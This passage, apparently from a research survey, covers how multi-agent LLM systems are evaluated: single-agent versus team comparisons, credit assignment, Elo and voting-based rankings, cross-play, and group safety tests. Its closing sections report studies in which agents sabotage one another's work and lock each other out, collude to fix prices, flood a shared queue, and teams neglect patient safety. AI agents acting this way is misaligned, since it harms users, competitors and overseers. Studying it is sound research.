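| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned. At 500 tokens or more, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. The debate team nearly caught up at 10,000 tokens, where the single agent had stopped gaining from extra tokens, so its larger share gave it little advantage.

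With the same 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used roughly 200 to 300 tokens, while the sequential team used about twice as many because each new call started a fresh round of reasoning. The single agent still scored higher, 33.1% against 28.7%.

The two systems often succeeded on different questions. Of 1,175 questions, both systems answered 265 correctly, only the single agent answered another 124 correctly, and only the team answered another 72 correctly. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had found the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply. Someone who could always pick the better of the two replies would score 39.2%. The team might therefore be useful as a second opinion, though a fair test would compare it with a second attempt by the single agent.

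### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C and pass on. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. The reasoning is simple. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then do whatever their recipient would have done. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of M.

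Real models don't make the best possible use of what they read, so a team can sometimes do better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text that one model, Qwen3-30B, had to work from. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the sequential team did clearly better, perhaps because working in separate steps helped it filter out the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic did not put the team ahead.

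The inequality also applies only if the team's messages come from the same information the single agent has. That holds for a written question, but not when agents collect information themselves. If three agents each read a different set of company filings, their messages can contain facts that a single agent with the same deadline never saw. This may be why teams did well on Finance Agent and poorly on Tran and Kiela's questions, which involved no tools.

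### The number of agents

Communication grows faster than the number of agents in a team. Kim and colleagues found that total turns grew roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a team would take a little over three times as many turns. When they tried teams of up to nine agents on BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

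*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents that build applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. That is a poor guide to the best team size, because the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew. For example, if four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the total rises from 400,000 to 640,000. The larger team is worth using only if it builds a better application or finishes sooner.

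### Comparing whole systems

Developers usually build teams of agents with a framework, a software library that handles prompts, tool calls and messages between agents. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of framework matters. They built the same agent designs in three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex) and ran each with three mid-priced models in six domains from three multi-agent benchmarks.

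Scores varied over an average range of 14.2 points when the model changed within a framework, and 12.4 points when the framework changed but the model stayed the same. On one benchmark's travel tasks, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in smolagents and 59.5 in LlamaIndex.

On the same tasks, GPT-5-mini did worst in smolagents. That framework requires a tool call at every step, so the model kept sending the user requests for clarification. After reaching the benchmark's limit of five questions, it misinterpreted the error message and repeated the call up to 23 times, often using at least ten times as many tokens as other models. Neither GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks nor the other models in smolagents behaved this way.

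Emde and colleagues chose models of similar strength, which makes the framework look more important, as in the earlier comparisons of scaffolds. Random variation also widens both ranges, because the best and worst of three noisy scores will differ even if the systems are equally good. The study did not compare teams with single agents, but if a team runs in one framework and the single agent in another, a 10-point difference between them could easily come from the framework.

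### Dividing the credit

When a team does well, its developer may want to know which agents contributed enough to justify their cost. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's score among its members. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds to the score when it joins the team, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a coding agent scores 50 alone, a checking agent scores 0 alone because it has nothing to check, and the two score 70 together.

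| Order of joining | Coder adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, then checker | 50 | 20 |
| Checker, then coder | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 10 |

The coder's share is 60 points and the checker's is 10, which add up to the team's score of 70. Crediting each agent with the points the team loses without it would instead give the coder 70 and the checker 20, a total of 90, which is more than the team scored.

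In general, agent *i* in a team N of *n* agents receives

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score of a smaller team S, and the sum covers every team without agent *i*, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which the members of S, and no other agents, join before agent *i*.

The number of runs grows quickly because the tester needs a score for every team that can be formed from the agents. The number of possible teams rises from three with two agents to 1,023 with ten. Running each of those 1,023 teams five times on 100 tasks takes 511,500 runs. Testers can reduce this number by randomly sampling the orders in which agents join the team, but the results are then less certain.

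The shares are uncertain even for a small team. If the scores of 50 and 70 each have a standard deviation of 3 points, the checker's share of 10 has a standard deviation of about 2.1 and a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 14.

Deciding what counts as removing an agent is harder. The developer could delete the checker and leave the coder as it was, or give the coder the checker's budget to review its own work. The second option comes closer to testing whether a team is worth having. If the coder scores 62 with the extra budget, its share rises to 66 and the checker's falls to 4.

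Some agents can't be removed without breaking the system. If an orchestrator relays every message between agents, the team scores zero without it, so the orchestrator gets a large share of the credit even if a short program could do the same job. Replacing an agent with a simple substitute is often more informative than deleting it, but the credit each agent gets then depends on the substitute.

### Finding the cause of a failure

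Shapley shares are averages over many tasks, so they don't explain why a team failed on a particular one. Developers usually start by classifying what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) proposed a widely used classification of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in how the developer specified the system, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. In one kind, an agent withholds information that another agent needs.

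*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work drew on 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks and used a language model to apply the labels at scale. Kim and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean annotators agreed 94% of the time.

Agreement between annotators shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the label identifies the cause. Two annotators can both correctly label a run as a checking failure when the original mistake was a wrong figure forty messages earlier.

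Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems. One agent invents a fact or sends a message to the wrong place, other agents build on the mistake, and the later errors hide the first one. The original error is harder to trace in longer runs, and Qi, Ma and colleagues consider tracing it by hand impractical at scale.

This is difficult partly because a failure may have no single cause. In an airline team, for example, one agent might misread the fare rules, a second might choose a flight based on that misreading, and a third might approve the booking without noticing. Correcting either the first agent or the third would have prevented the failure. Under a rule that attributes a failure to the earliest decisive mistake, the first agent would be responsible, but the developer might find it easier to improve the third.

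Testers can check a suspected cause of a failure by correcting one step and rerunning the task from there, but a single success could be luck. Testing each step of a 40-step run ten times would take 400 partial runs to explain one failure.

Asking a model to read the log and identify the agent and step that caused the failure takes much less work, but the tester has to know how often the model is right. The tester also needs to report accuracy for the agent and the step separately, because the odds of guessing them correctly differ. Random guessing would name the right agent a third of the time in a team of three, but the right step only one time in 40 in a 40-step log. A model that is right half the time would therefore be only modestly helpful for identifying the agent but very helpful for finding the step.

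### Measuring what gets lost

Tests with a planted item avoid much of this uncertainty, because the tester knows what to look for and where it started. Mazumder and colleagues used this principle to build a benchmark of 900 tasks in software and data engineering. In their example, a team of agents prepares software for release. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, a second names a different image, and a third combines their messages into a release file. The file is complete and valid, so it passes the usual checks, but the verified image is missing from it.

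To measure such losses, they gave one agent a distinctive identifier and recorded how far it travelled. If the team has four layers and the identifier reaches only the second, the score is 50%. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B averaged 94.0%, GPT-4.1 mini 80.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 62.6%. Only exact copies count, so an agent that describes the item correctly in other words still loses points.

The benchmark's three other measures are how often an agent abandons an instruction under pressure from others, how far a false statement spreads, and how often private details from one task turn up in the next. No model was best on all four measures, so a single score for teamwork would hide the models' different strengths. Qwen was best at passing on the identifier and keeping to instructions, while GPT-4.1 mini was best at resisting false statements and keeping private details out of the next task.

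The team's layout accounted for 7% to 40% of the variation in whether the identifier survived, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, nearly all identifiers survived when agents could communicate directly. The average score was 78% in branching teams and 50% in teams where several agents' messages converged on one.

Some of this is unsurprising, since a message that goes straight to its destination has fewer chances to get lost. Comparing losses per handover is more useful, and by that measure an agent that had to merge messages from several others dropped the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as an agent in a simple chain. Mazumder and colleagues' inspection of the logs suggests that agents merging messages easily leave out an item that only one of the messages mentions. However, they wrote different tasks for different layouts, which may account for some of the effect.

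They also did not test whether losing the identifier made teams fail. A tester could find out by restoring the identifier at the point where it disappeared and rerunning the task from there.

A planted identifier lets evaluators trace one item of information. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked everything the agents said. It used a language model to break each message into single claims and match them across agents and rounds. It then measured how much the agents' claims agreed, how many distinct claims the group made, and how much of the original information survived.

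Groups of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini discussed 40 short news cases. In some groups, every agent received the whole group's contributions, or a summary of them, between rounds. In others, each agent passed its notes to the next. Agreement started at about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both kinds of group. By the end of a discussion, it had risen to 0.63 in the groups that pooled their contributions and fallen to 0.29 in those that passed notes. The pooling groups also made fewer distinct claims.

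In one of the pooling methods, extra instructions also reduced the share of the original news that the agents preserved, from 77% under the basic procedure to 51% under the full set of rules. Those rules pushed the agents to say new things in limited space.

These discussions had no correct answer to compare with, so agreement among the agents doesn't mean they were right. Whether a narrower or a broader discussion is better depends on the job. A team researching a merger benefits from agents that find different facts, but a team booking a flight needs every agent to use the same fare rules and customer card.

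## Scores that depend on the other agents

When two customers' agents compete for the last economy seat, each agent's success rate depends partly on how fast the other is. An agent's success can also depend on its partners, because it can only hand over work smoothly to a partner that understands its messages. An agent that deals with others may therefore have a different score for each set of opponents or partners rather than a single score.

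### A cycle and a copy

Suppose three negotiating agents, A, B and C, play one another many times. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each agent wins 90% of its games against one rival and 10% against the other, so all three average 50%.

Someone then enters a copy of A, which scores 50% against A and does as well as A against B and C. A still averages (90 + 10 + 50) / 3 = 50%. B now faces two opponents that usually beat it, so its average drops to (10 + 10 + 90) / 3, or 37%. C faces two that it usually beats and rises to 63%, which makes it look like the best agent even though none of the three has changed.

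Such cycles occur in practice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among programs that play Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second beat a program named Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games.

### What Elo ratings hide

Many leaderboards for competing agents use the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players *i* and *j* have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted chance that *i* wins is

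p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant (usually 16 or 32) times the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. With enough games, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

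One number per player can't represent a cycle. A, B and C all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest in games that one side wins 90% of the time. Adding the copy of A makes the predictions worse (the ratings below are set to average 1500):

| Agent | Average win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| C | 63% | 1572 |
| A and its copy | 50% | 1500 |
| B | 37% | 1428 |

C's lead of 144 points implies that it beats B 70% of the time, but B wins 90% of their games. In the Go example, the Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

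Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many close games against B bring the ratings of A and C closer together. Leaderboards for language-model agents are vulnerable to this problem because many entries are variations on the same few models.

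### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to remove the effect of copies. Imagine two people who each choose a mix of agents to send into a match, and want their own mix to win. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither person can improve alone. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. An agent's rating is then its average log-odds of winning against that mix:

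rating of i = Σ p_j × ln(w_ij / (1 − w_ij))

Here p_j is agent *j*'s share of the mix and w_ij is how often *i* beats *j*. In the original cycle each agent has a share of one third. A gets ln 9, or 2.2, against B and −2.2 against C, so its rating is zero, as are the ratings of B and C. When the copy of A enters, the two split A's share and have a sixth each. All the ratings stay at zero, which is correct because no agent is best.

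However, the equilibrium can ignore most of the data. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and everyone else's rating depends only on their results against it. The method also works for agents and tasks, with one side choosing the tasks that are hardest for the agents. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents that had played 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight. After they added a human player and a random one, four games again received weight, but only one of them was from the original four.

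Nash averaging can also produce results that look odd. On AgentBench, the early test of language models in eight environments, GPT-4 came first on every task but one. Nash averaging put most of the weight on that one task, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't let the user choose the weights. Its protection against copies is also hard to extend to games with more players and partly shared interests. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), an earlier extension to such games did not guarantee that protection.

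### Counting results as votes

Lanctot and colleagues treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents by their results, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. A tester doesn't have to decide how many seconds in a race equal one goal in a football match, because only the order within each event counts. The choice of rule determines which properties the ranking has:

| Voting rule | Picks an agent that beats every other head to head | Copies don't change the ranking | A winner on two separate sets of tasks wins on both together |
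|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (counts head-to-head wins) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs (locks in the largest majorities first) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always picks a definite winner can have both the first and the third property. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by returning probabilities. For the cycle of A, B and C, they give each agent a probability of one third, which at least shows that the agents form a cycle.

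All these rules discard the size of a win. An agent that wins six tasks by one point and loses four by fifty would rank above its rival. A duplicated task also counts as an extra vote, which Lanctot and colleagues accept because it lets testers give important tasks more weight.

They also tested how well the rankings predict new games, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. Copeland's rule predicted the order of finish best, and significantly better than Elo, but it offers no protection against copies. Borda did worse than Elo. The test did not include maximal lotteries, the rule with the strongest guarantees.

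None of these methods helps someone who already knows the opponent very much. A company whose rival uses B should choose A, and it can learn this only from the table of pairwise results.

### Partners from the same training and strangers

A similar problem arises even when all the agents want the same outcome. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both score 1 point for any of nine levers that look identical, or 0.9 for the tenth.

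Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers that score 1, and will get that score every time. Two agents from separate training runs have a one in nine chance of choosing the same lever, so their expected score is 0.11. The lever that scores 0.9 is the best choice with a partner from a separate run because it is the only one with a different score.

*Self-play* means testing an agent with the partner it trained with, or with a copy of itself. *Cross-play* means testing it with a partner from a separate source. If J(i, j) is the score when agent *i* takes the first seat and agent *j* the second, then for S agents

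self-play = (1 / S) × Σ J(i, i)

cross-play = (1 / (S(S − 1))) × Σ J(i, j), over all pairs with i ≠ j

A large gap between the two scores means that the agents rely on private conventions. Hu and colleagues measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. Their agents learned by trial and error and were not language models.

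| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (a standard method) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equal if they are compared only in self-play. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents agents from learning some of these codes by shuffling the colours differently for each partner during training.

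Cross-play can still overstate how well an agent will do with real strangers. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier agent trained by self-play. The earlier agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75, also well below its cross-play results. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar decline for Other-Play in three-player Hanabi, from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a human-like bot.

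Independent developers might also interpret the same training method differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) by varying technical details of Other-Play and keeping the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with others from the same version and 4.85 with those from different versions. Repeated training runs may therefore adequately substitute for separate implementations, but the study covers one method in one game, and independent teams would probably differ in more ways.

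### Language models as partners

Language models learn from much of the same human text, so they may share more conventions than the earlier Hanabi agents did. There is some evidence for this. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. At Hanabi, Grok 3 Mini averages 14.9 with copies of itself, and o4-mini averages 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, with no sign of the collapse seen in earlier agents. The result covers only one pair of models, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

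Playing with a copy can be a disadvantage. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), knowing that the partner was the same model helped when both agents had to make the same choice. When they had to choose differently, they still tended to make the same choice, because identical reasoning gives neither agent a reason to yield. Two copies of one booking agent might likewise keep trying to book the same seat.

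A model's general ability may also be a poor guide to how well its copies work together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested ten copies of a model together for 20 rounds in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Groups of o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between group performance and Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard, was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal between o3-mini and o3 is more striking, but it doesn't show how either would do with a different partner, since each worked only with copies of itself.

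### Melting Pot

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) test how agents perform alongside unfamiliar agents. They imagine a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope in both cases.

Melting Pot separates the game (the *substrate*) from the other players in it (the *background population*). The agents under test, called the *focal population*, may practise the game as much as they like but never meet the background players before the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this isolates social skill, since the rules are already familiar. There are three kinds of test:

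- In *resident* mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them.
- In *visitor* mode, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the others' habits.
- In *universalization* mode, copies of one tested agent fill every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The main score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. Testers can also report the background players' reward, which shows whether the tested agents do well at others' expense.

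In the first results from Leibo and colleagues, which covered more than 80 scenarios, some agents scored well only when playing with each other. Some agents had been trained to maximise the whole group's reward. In a stag hunt, where cooperation brings the highest reward but is risky if others don't join in, two types of these agents did about as well in self-play as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar agents, their scores fell much closer to random play, because they had only learned to cooperate and defectors exploited them. But selfish training wasn't always better. In a game about keeping a shared river clean, only agents trained for the group's benefit did significantly better than random.

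### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the resident and visitor tests to language-model agents. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a language model acts as game master and decides the outcome of each agent's action. In the 2024 contest, agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages and compete in a reality show. All entrants used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the entries differed only in their scaffolds.

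The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The average score on the 14 held-out scenarios was 0.426, on a scale from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

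In the first round, the agents mostly met background players written by the organisers. The top five and the baseline then played one another:

| Agent | First-round Elo | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
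| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

In the final, first-round leader megamind came last and cgcal, which had been fourth, won. Part of this could be chance, because megamind's first-round lead over cgcal was only 24 Elo points, which implies beating it 53% of the time. The rankings also depended on the method used. Different voting rules placed cgcal anywhere from second to thirteenth in the first round, and three of them put megamind fourth in the final. But all of them gave the same top three in the final as Elo, so cgcal's win doesn't depend on the method.

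The two agents' designs may explain this. Megamind chose from a set of personalities to counter the opponents it observed, while cgcal looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit. A strategy built to counter others might work better against the organisers' scripted players than against strong entrants, but the contest did not test this.

### Newer models in games of mixed interests

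The behavior of more recent models still depends heavily on the other agents. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, players pay into a common fund, and if it misses its target, they may all lose the money they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had models play this game with three partners who each contributed a fixed amount. For four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the model paid. The level of risk and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5%.

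The models reacted to their partners, but often not to their own advantage. None kept all its money when that was the best response. When a group contained two different models, whether it reached its target depended on which two they were. A single player who stopped paying in the last round could make a group of fair contributors miss its target. A model's average over all groups would not show these effects.

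An agent can also be a good player but a weaker partner, so *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) scores each agent in both roles. The TALENTS agent had the highest average in both, but other agents' results varied widely with the partner and the environment's layout.

An agent's score can depend as much on the rules of the game as on its partner. *CoopEval* (2026) tested every pairing of a set of recent models in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. The models acted selfishly throughout when the game had no mechanism to encourage cooperation, but often cooperated when it had one. Some mechanisms worked far better than others. A low cooperation score may therefore reflect the incentives the tester chose more than a fixed trait of the model.

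### Choosing the reference population

Any score of this kind needs a *reference population*, the set of agents everyone under test faces. If the tester keeps the same partners for years, a score from 2026 is comparable with one from 2024, but the partners become less like the agents users will meet. The Concordia entrants, for example, all ran on a small model from 2024, so they would be poor stand-ins for the agents people use at the end of 2026.

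When an agent's partners are fixed, developers can also tailor the agent to them. Several Concordia participants said their agents scored much higher on the public practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which may be a sign of such overfitting.

Testing an agent with current partners keeps the test relevant, but an unchanged agent's score can then fall because the competition improved. An Elo rating of 1550 can therefore reflect different levels of skill in different years. Leibo and colleagues expected to add newer agents to Melting Pot's background populations over time, which would make the test harder and prevent direct comparison with earlier scores.

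A tester could use both populations, with a small fixed set for tracking change and a current set for choosing an agent. When the current set changes, running some agents with both the old and new partners would show how much of a change in scores comes from the partners. Zhu and colleagues recommend this check when a benchmark changes version, but it works only if the new partners affect all agents about equally. That often won't be true for agents whose results depend on particular partners.

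Publishing the results for each pairing lets users choose their own reference population. Suppose agent X scores 80 with copies of itself and 40 with strangers, while agent Y scores 60 with both. X is the better choice only if more than half of its encounters will be with copies, so the answer for a self-driving car would depend on its market share. However, testing larger groups takes many more tests. Twenty agents make 210 possible pairs and 8,855 possible groups of four, counting those that include copies of the same agent.

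## Testing whether groups of agents behave safely

Developers mostly test the safety of one agent at a time, but a group may be unsafe even if every agent in it has passed. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tasks in two practical settings and found that a team can behave less ethically than a single model.

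The conclusion depends on three assumptions: that each agent behaves in the group as it did alone, that the group's harm is the sum of the harm each agent would do separately, and that the tests covered the situations a group creates.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

An agent may be less careful when others share the work. For example, if a careful reviewer misses half of the faults in a program, three such reviewers working independently would together miss 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if each is less careful because two others are checking, and catches only 20%, together they would miss 0.8³, or 51%. The three would then do slightly worse than one careful reviewer, and testing each reviewer alone would not reveal this.

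The 51% figure also depends on the reviewers' mistakes being unrelated. If they all overlook the same faults, together they still miss 80%. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents were building a game, and 18 of them independently chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code.

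A group of agents is riskier than any one member, even when the agents don't affect each other. If each of nine agents independently has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. Only a difference between the group's actual risk and this figure is an interaction effect.

Some harms do not add up in this way. An agent that repeatedly checks whether a computer is free does little damage alone. But when Anthropic had a group of agents share a job queue with no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

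Agents' average behaviour can also hide how groups perform. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete all eight jobs only if they sent at least six requests to option A and at least two to option B. In a version where groups mixed their choices better, nine of the 24 groups completed every job, although the total number of requests to A hardly changed (158 of 216, against 160). For example, if 18 groups sent every request to A and six sent every request to B, three quarters of the requests would go to A, but no group would complete all its jobs.

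Finally, a test of one agent cannot cover situations that need several. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

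Developers rarely publish safety tests of groups of agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) found only two examples in the system cards that accompany new models: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable. Failure to cooperate when it is desirable is *miscoordination* if the agents share a goal and *conflict* if their goals differ. *Collusion* is undesirable cooperation, such as price fixing.

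Anthropic created a conflict by assigning three agents to each convert the same program into a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them and began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. Each agent was following its own instructions, which illustrates Hammond and colleagues' point that making agents loyal to their users does not prevent conflict when the users want different things.

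To test for collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without any direct channel, by watching the public listings.

A safety test therefore has to specify when cooperation is desirable. The agents that agreed a truce would score well on a general measure of cooperativeness, but so would the ones that fixed prices.

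### Teams in which nobody checks the whole system

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of miscoordination. It compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the coders could not message one another.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, half of those with sepsis.

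The other programming task was a news recommender. It had to select 50 articles with many views and little misinformation, although the popular articles were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task, and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the team scored below the single agent:

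| Claude model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A tester could not have predicted either gap from the single agent's score, or one gap from the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders leave an emergency to someone else. A language model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Any of a team's nine agents could have done this, but with Mythos Preview, the teams tested the program and found problems less often than the single agent, and were less likely to fix the problems they found.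 Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the program.

The researchers used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. On the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team on average across the models. When they compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the recommender, the difference shrank only from 12.4 points to 10.4, and the change was not statistically significant. Teams noticed harm in only about 7% of runs there, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

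The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so the design caused the difference in scores. They did not assign the testing and fixing, so something else might have caused both those behaviours and the better scores. The model that read the logs had to quote evidence for every judgement, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements.

The researchers then tried changes to the team. These are the average gains in safety score over the original team, in percentage points:

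| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, though it did not fully eliminate the gap on the recommender, where the lead alone made almost no difference.

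Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, but making one coder responsible for it worked much better.

A team that chose lower costs was arguably also doing what the user asked, since the two goals conflicted. The study treats the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent had all the information and its developer had trained it to behave well. That is reasonable for sepsis, where the instructions said that a missed case was fatal, but the gap between the team and the single agent reflects a different choice between the goals as well as careless work. Staying within an assigned role is also often the safe choice, because an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work could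 cause different accidents.

In another test, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, and a model graded the ethics of each proposal. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller for most of the newer models. However, the analysis excluded runs that produced no proposal, including 124 of 150 single-agent runs in one case. If the agent declined an unethical request in many of those runs, the comparison left out its safest behaviour.

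### One agent for everyone or one for each user

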